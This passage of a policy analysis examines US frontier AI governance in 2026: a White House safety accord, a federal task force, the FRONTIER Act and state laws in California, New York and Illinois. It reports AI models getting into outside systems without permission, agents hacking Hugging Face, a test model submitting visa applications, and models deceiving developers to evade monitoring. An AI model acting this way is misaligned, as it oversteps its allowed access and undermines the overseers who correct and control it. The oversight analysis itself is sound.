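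They also promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This goes further than anything in the 2023 commitments, at least on paper. If a company's test shows that a model exceeds its published threshold, and the company releases the model without an adequate safeguard, it has broken its promise, and outsiders who learn of the result can see that.

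But each company sets its own thresholds, and can set them so high that no model is likely to reach them soon, or define them so loosely that almost any result counts as below them. The Seoul text also lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. The text is even weaker on outside scrutiny, because companies need only explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics are involved in the process.

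The Seoul text has served better as a model for legislation than the 2023 commitments. In 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks much like those in the Seoul text. These frameworks remain voluntary at the federal level.

### The accord's four layers

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It fits on one page, with a second for the signatures. The Western Journal quotes the central passages at length, and they oblige each company to set up four layers of "controls and audits":

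- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
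- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the teams and auditors and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The internal controls must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the accord's most demanding phrase because it commits the companies to a result, while most of the accord concerns procedure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had also reported models reaching beyond their test environments. If the promise is taken literally, one more break-in of that kind would breach it.

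The internal team's effectiveness will depend on its standing in the company. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. Under the accord, the internal team and the auditors report directly to the board committee, so that a chief executive cannot easily keep bad news from the directors. This is a sensible design, but directors are less independent at some companies than at others. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace the committee members who oversee him.

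A more basic weakness is that the accord's auditor checks whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks a company's accounts against rules the company did not write. A developer that monitors only a tenth of its agents' activity could receive a clean report, provided that monitoring works as designed. Shared standards would fix this, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Until they do, two companies could both pass their audits with very different levels of safety. Business Standard notes that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method.

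The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was giving a speech at a company event that day. Hindustan Times lists several people who attended the White House meeting but did not sign: Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir.

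The absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the accord matters most, because both train their own general-purpose models. Both made the 2023 commitments, as did Palantir. xAI is the only signatory of the accord that did not join the Biden administration's 2023 round, and eleven companies that did join that round are absent from the accord.

| | 2023 commitments | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they cover | 16 companies; promises about particular models apply to those more powerful than the best of mid-2023 | Six companies and their frontier models |
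| What the companies promise | Testing, information sharing, security, rewards for finding flaws, labels for AI content, public reports, research on harm to society, useful applications | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor, a board committee |
| How precise | Specific on what tests and reports must cover, vague on research and applications | Specific on who checks and who reports to whom, vague on what counts as a good enough control |
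| What they must publish | A report with each significant new model | Nothing under the four layers; since December, a plan for technical controls |
| Who checks | Independent experts help with testing, but nobody checks compliance | The internal team, an auditor not appointed by the government, and the board committee |
| What follows a breach | No penalty in the text | No penalty in the text; the company is to fix problems that the checks reveal |

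The accord provides for more outside checking than the 2023 commitments but less public disclosure. In 2023 the companies promised to publish a report on each important model, but no outsider had a formal role in confirming its contents. Under the accord, an outside auditor examines the companies' controls but sends the findings to a committee of directors. The two sets of promises would work better together, since the 2023 commitments still require public reports from every signatory except xAI, and an auditor could confirm that those reports are accurate. Neither text provides for this.

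The accord gives outsiders a clearer role than the Seoul commitments do, but none of its four layers contains a threshold or a promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company could discover that its controls do not work, report this to its board, start fixing them and keep selling the model without violating the accord.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His description does not settle whether a court could hold a company to any of these promises, or the legal status of the agreements under which CAISI tests models for the government.

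### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Clayton leads it with Kupor, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Force is to coordinate federal work on AI and handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure.

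The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so its 120 days run out around 12 February 2027. By then it has to report on the risks of AI and on what responsibility the federal government should have for them. Under the charter, the Force is to plan for threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition", a phrase that Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'* takes from the Wall Street Journal. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The concern is reasonable, but it also applies to voluntary schemes, and the administration had just adopted a safety accord drafted by the head of one of the companies it covers.

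The charter also directs the Force to improve the government's response "under existing authorities", so it gives the group no new power over companies. According to a White House account cited by Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability". Clayton has said separately that the group will consider what Congress could do.

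Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). This goes beyond what the companies signed, since none of the accord's four layers requires them to report accidents to the government. The Force's leaders have still spoken as if companies had that duty. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, they warned all AI companies against "delayed notification", weak corrective measures and any refusal to accept responsibility.

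The Force cannot impose penalties to back this up, but its members have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies that deceive consumers, and Michael helps run a department that buys a great deal of technology. In June, a Commerce Department restriction on foreign users led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone, which showed how much damage an existing power can do. A company might therefore answer the Force's questions promptly even though it has no legal duty to. This pressure differs from law because officials can apply it to one company and spare another, and a company in favor with the White House has less to fear.

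### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no timetable until members of the Force met the companies on 3 December, with SpaceX now in place of xAI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, printed much of the White House statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a fuller version of the passage on technical controls. The table includes the deadline from that passage along with those already mentioned.

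| Date | Step | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | "agreed" | Firm |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | "agreed" | Firm |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | "agreed" | Firm |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls | "committed" | Firm |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance | "will aim to" | Aim |

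"Firm" here means only that the companies gave an unqualified promise. The wording on the board committee is softer, possibly because a company might first have to find suitable directors. Under that wording, a company whose committee has not met by February will not have broken its promise.

By the end of December, each company must announce a roadmap and timeline for the technical controls that monitor its models and keep them out of other people's systems. The White House set no deadline for having those controls running, so each company will choose its own. The minimum standards, due a month after the roadmaps, are described as "internal", which suggests that each company may write its own.

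The order of the steps is also slightly odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably use to judge the controls. Hiring auditors early could help if they point out weaknesses while a company is still designing its system, but an auditor who has helped design a control is less independent when assessing it later. On a literal reading, a company could meet every deadline by hiring people, publishing a plan, writing a standard and holding a meeting, before putting any new control into operation.

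## The case for binding federal rules

Supporters of binding rules can believe that all six signatories mean to keep the accord and still want a law, because they expect companies to break even sincere promises when keeping them becomes expensive. They add that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage, and that nobody can repair a large enough catastrophe afterwards.

A safety promise is easy to keep until it conflicts with a product launch. Keeping it may then mean delaying a model for months or switching off one that customers pay for, so the company has the most reason to withdraw the promise just when the public needs it. A federal statute would still bind the company at that point, because the company can't rewrite a statute at will as it can its own safety framework.

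Competition makes this worse, because a developer that spends longer on testing can lose customers to one that doesn't. When Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI law in September 2025, it argued that without legal requirements, developers would have growing reasons to cut back safety and disclosure programs to compete. A rule that binds every American developer would remove the careful developer's disadvantage against domestic rivals. It wouldn't slow developers in China, so the strength of the argument depends partly on how much the rule would delay American developers.

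Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, could in the worst case produce a model beyond effective human control, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A court can make a developer pay for damage but can't bring such a model back under control. This is a good reason to act before the harm occurs, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on prevention. The same reasoning would justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable disaster, so supporters of binding rules also have to show that the danger is likely enough to matter.

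WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. An executive who would not slow down alone may welcome a rule that slows everyone. The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem in ice hockey, where players went without helmets for a slight advantage even though many would have accepted a rule requiring them. Executives may also want regulation because, as Vance has argued, onerous rules favor incumbents.

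### How strict the rules should be

The mildest proposals let developers decide whether to release a model, but require them to report accidents, publish how they assess dangers, and let outsiders check their work. Anthropic proposed rules of this kind for the largest developers in July 2025. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, says that large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

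OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to increase AI capabilities more slowly, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with him. AI company employees have also backed a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Someone can want a slower pace without supporting a particular law, since companies could try to slow down by agreement instead of being required to by Congress.

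Stricter proposals would let the government test a model or stop its release. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants officials to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and also calls for mandatory incident reports and liability rules. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Energy Department test the most powerful systems for dangerous behavior. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the fine for not complying would be at least $1 million a day.

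In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, announced a bill that would require government testing of AI models, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their model weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The NSA could then test a model thoroughly without relying on the developer's own results, but spies would have one more place to steal the weights from.

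The strictest proposals would require a license for the most capable systems or ban them. Altman suggested a federal licensing agency when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing and deploying superintelligence. According to their summary, the ban would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Nobody can test a model before training it, so a ban on development would probably need an indirect limit, such as a cap on computation, which could also block some harmless models.

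### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The main bill in the House combines disclosure duties with a limited power to stop a model. It began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft also covered workforce training, cybersecurity, research and fraud. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

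Obernolte put the rules for frontier developers in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which he introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty, and a company at a higher level must also meet the requirements of the lower ones.

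| Level | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register with the Commerce Department |
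| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Hire a licensed organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The computation threshold is the same as in Biden's order, except that later training, such as fine-tuning, now counts toward the total. The money thresholds are new. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the June draft covered companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. That test would have missed a start-up that spent billions of investors' money on training but had little revenue. The new test covers more of these firms, but a laboratory with no revenue would still be exempt from the framework and audit duties, however much it spent.

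A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computation. This limit partly supports Scott Kupor's objection to static rules.

### Catastrophic risk and incident reports

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

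- give help that is not publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, and lawful federal activity is exempt. The definition also excludes slower harms, such as a gradual loss of jobs or thousands of small frauds that never amount to one incident.

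A company must tell the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a "critical safety incident" has occurred, even if fewer than 50 people have died. These incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The under secretary must also set up a confidential channel through which anyone can report an incident.

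Unlike the main computer-crime statute, the reporting duty doesn't depend on intent. In the earlier example of an agent that escapes a test, the developer would probably have to report the episode as a loss of control. But the bill doesn't define that phrase, and a company could argue that an agent it shut down within an hour was never out of control. Large developers would also have to send the government summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

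### Two kinds of audit

Large developers would have a year after the law's enactment to publish a safety framework much like those promised at Seoul, and they would have to follow it. The framework would have to cover decisions to use a model internally as well as decisions to release it. Companies could change their frameworks, but they would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any important change. The under secretary would write minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with a document that committed it to almost nothing.

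An outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed its own framework. Neither firm could hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the findings. This audit resembles the one in the White House accord, which tests whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

Very large developers would also need an "independent verification organization", licensed by the under secretary, to assess whether their safeguards are good enough. The organization would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have two weeks to tell the organization how it would respond to any recommended corrections, and the organization would then have a week to give its opinion of that response. The public would get a redacted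 version of the report.

Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a medical model is expected to save 1,000 lives and has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that kills 10,000 people. Its expected toll is 100 lives, so on a simple calculation it passes, even if a cheap safeguard could have removed the danger. A stricter test would require developers to make every reasonably practicable improvement. The bill also fines companies that don't respond to recommendations, but it doesn't itself require companies to follow them.

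Very large developers would have a year to hire a licensed organization, starting when the under secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. An administration that disliked the law could therefore delay assessments by issuing no licenses. The licensed organizations would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity could attract small expert groups that could never insure themselves against a billion-dollar claim, but the main penalty for careless work would then be losing the license.

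### Emergency orders and penalties

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, but would first give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem if there was time. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the department would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the department would have to show that the evidence supports the order.

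A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. Companies could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds while it was in force. A developer could lose six weeks of sales before a judge reviewed the evidence.

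Companies would gain some protection in return, because no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, notes that without a clear statute, both governments and developers may be unsure how to manage advanced systems. But the clause might not have prevented the Commerce Department's June restriction on Anthropic's models, because officials could act on other grounds, such as export control.

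Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Breaches of most other duties carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. At that rate, a violation lasting a year could cost a company just inside the top level, with average annual revenue of about $1.7 billion, about a fifth of its revenue for the year. The best-known developers earn far more, so a court order to comply, which the attorney general could request, might matter more to them than the fine.

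The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's clause overriding state laws would have lapsed after three years. The draft also protected employees who report dangers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, but the Act does not.

### Objections and replies

Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. Even companies that dislike regulation have reasons to want a federal law, because without one they could face different rules in different states. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promises a uniform national standard for reporting, audits and transparency in its announcement of the bill, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The sponsors address the worry that disclosure will expose trade secrets by letting companies redact them from published reports.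 An official can challenge redactions in the verification reports as too broad.

Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, a libertarian Republican, objected to Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would require every advanced model to have a kill switch that its developer could use. Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

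In reply to such concerns, Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models. A doctor using prescription software would have no duties under it. The bill also partly addresses Paul's point about ignorance, since incident reports would give Congress facts that it now gets only if companies choose to disclose them. David Sacks's fear that officials would use their power over releases to control speech is less warranted under this bill, because an emergency order requires a catastrophic risk, which dissenting output doesn't create.

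Other critics think the sponsors concede too much. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's limits on state lawmakers "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Liz Shuler, who heads the AFL-CIO labor federation, also opposed the limits. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

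The sponsors answered part of this criticism when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the bill would override state duties on developers only in the areas where it creates federal ones: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. This override is narrower than the draft's, but it would also be permanent, which is a loss for critics who wanted a temporary federal law that states could later improve on.

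### Progress in Congress and prospects after January

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that Congress could combine the pieces of the original draft in time for a December floor vote. It is unclear whether the hearing took place. Speaker Mike Johnson, who controls the House schedule until the new Congress convenes, had said that lawmakers should not rush AI legislation.

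Senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any senator can stop by objecting. Warner requested it for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 29 September, the day Trump signed the accord. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) names Ted Cruz as the objector, citing Warner's office. It is unclear how closely this bill follows the testing bill Warner announced in July. Cruz had been negotiating his own bill, which would let the government block unsafe models, so his objection doesn't show that he opposes all binding rules. Paul had objected to Kennedy's kill-switch bill on 16 September. Neither episode shows how many senators would have voted for the bills.

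Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed that NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Bills that have not become law by 3 January will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

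Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. It should appeal more to critics of the June draft, but Republicans would lose much of what the original bill offered them because stricter state laws would remain in force.

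The House's Democratic majority can pass Trahan's version without Republican votes. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes under the current rules, so all 56 Democrats and four Republicans would have to vote for it. The bill would then need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Public opinion gives some Republicans a reason to cooperate. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cited by Hendrix, 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills, and one of its three chairs is Republican Nathaniel Moran.

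A bill limited to disclosure, incident reports and audits has the best chance of attracting those Republicans, because it would build on the overlap between developers and safety advocates that Liccardo describes. Its supporters could also try to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass, as lawmakers are now trying to do with chip export controls in the annual defense bill. Trump would then have to reject the whole package to stop the AI rules.

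## The case for state laws, and the federal effort to override them

California, New York and Illinois have enacted many of the duties that the FRONTIER Act would impose nationwide. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress convenes. The Trump administration wants to replace such laws with a light national standard. Congress has so far refused to override them, so the administration has turned to lawsuits and federal grants.

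### What state officials want

Defenders of state laws usually start by pointing out that Congress has not acted. In September 2025, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the first state law aimed specifically at frontier developers. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he argued that California should help shape AI policy beyond its borders "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

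Some Republicans also want states to regulate AI. After Trump signed order 14365 against state AI laws in December 2025, Florida governor Ron DeSantis insisted that his state would keep regulating AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it. At a Washington panel on 1 December, he called the states "laboratories of democracy" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The idea goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that one state could try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country.

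The argument that states serve as laboratories is partly right. States can show whether a rule is workable, and SB 53 gave Congress a working example to copy. The FRONTIER Act repeats its computation threshold and much of its definition of catastrophic risk. But the states will have trouble showing whether a rule makes models safer, because the three state laws are nearly identical and apply to the same few companies. Illinois will require yearly audits and the other two states won't, but the large developers operate in all three, so nobody will be able to compare audited developers with unaudited ones.

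Many state officials want a federal law too. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked congressional leaders for mandatory safety testing and public findings on incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). They also asked Congress to rule out preemption (federal law displacing state law) and to let state officials enforce federal AI rules alongside their own.

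Fiefia would instead have states handle children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That is a large concession, because all three frontier laws address catastrophic risk. The harm from a stolen model or an engineered virus would not be confined to Illinois. The states' best argument for regulating such dangers is that Congress has not acted, and that argument would be much weaker if Congress passed an adequate law.

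### The case for a single rule

A developer trains one model and sells it across the country, so if a large state requires a change, the developer will probably make it for everyone. People in other states will then live with a rule they had no vote on. This objection is strongest against laws that affect what a model can do, and weaker against SB 53, which mostly requires developers to disclose information and keep their commitments. People in other states can read those disclosures too.

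Business groups worry more about inconsistent rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told the December panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also expects states to define AI products differently, and thinks some services could withdraw from states where compliance becomes too hard for a small firm. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

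Few of those bills concern frontier safety. Most of the AI bills in state legislatures that year proposed protections such as limits on deepfakes and notices that a user is talking to a chatbot, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, which cites the Brookings Institution. Lawyers disagree about whether the frontier laws add to the problem. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common regulatory model, since Illinois's law closely tracks those of the other two states.

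The second view fits the texts of the laws better. A developer that meets the shortest deadline and hires an auditor can satisfy most of the requirements in all three laws with a single program. It would still have to file with separate agencies and satisfy three attorneys general, who might interpret the same safety framework differently. But most of these duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, so Schruers's point about small firms applies mainly to other AI laws.

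The states accept the case for uniformity inside their own borders. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois law bars municipalities from regulating frontier models.

Differences between states could grow after the midterms. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and Lau and colleagues note that the party took full control of six more state governments. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because each new state law gives someone a reason to defend it.

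### How a company's own framework becomes a legal duty

At Seoul in 2024, the leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 makes this compulsory for large frontier developers, which must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Suppose a company's framework says it will not release a model that helps novices make biological weapons until its safeguards pass a certain test. If the company releases the model before the test, it has broken the law, and the state attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million.

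SB 53 also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. A company that ignores its framework but claims to follow it therefore violates two provisions. The ban on misleading statements doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53 requires each company to write its own technical rules and review them at least once a year, which lets the law keep up with the technology. But, as with the Seoul commitments, a company can choose easy rules. Its framework must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum for any of them, so a company could apparently comply by writing that it rarely uses outside evaluators.

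A company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. An executive who finds that a new model exceeds a threshold could raise the threshold, release the model and explain the change three weeks later. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to enforce against them. New York tries to limit this by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects.

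When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She later signed amendments that brought the act close to SB 53. The table uses the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the summary of the Illinois law in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

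| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California |
| What they must publish | Large developers: a safety framework. All: a report with each new model, which for large developers must summarize catastrophic-risk assessments | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
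| Must the company follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident deadlines | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| Audits | None required | None required | Yearly, by an independent third party, from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
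| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits on 1 January 2028 |

The three laws set different reporting deadlines, but all define "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agent in the earlier example, which escaped a test and copied another firm's files, hurt nobody. Its developer would have to report the escape only if the agent had deceived the developer to evade monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

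The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the best-known developers. A lawsuit could still hurt a company more than the fine, because it would have to explain in court why it ignored its own published policy.

California and Illinois protect employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing these risks. These employees can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. New York's amended RAISE Act has no such provision, but it does create an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could respond to new technology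 without waiting for the legislature.

Under all three laws, federal standards can substitute for some state requirements. In California and New York, a state office may let companies meet the incident-reporting requirement by following an equivalent or stricter federal law, regulation or guidance document. Illinois allows this for more of its requirements, but only if the federal regime also requires independent audits.

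### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the people who audit AI companies but don't require any company to hire an auditor. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said Californians can't expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but doesn't license auditors.

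From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California, defined as one that assesses controls a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the same company in the previous 12 months. These independence rules address a weakness of the White House accord, under which an auditor could help design a company's controls and later assess them. But an audit done only for the accord would probably fall outside the California law, because no state law requires it.

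SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state designates expert groups as independent verification organizations. A company has some reason to use an auditor even when it isn't required to, because one of the two laws allows an audit to reduce its legal liability for harm caused by AI.

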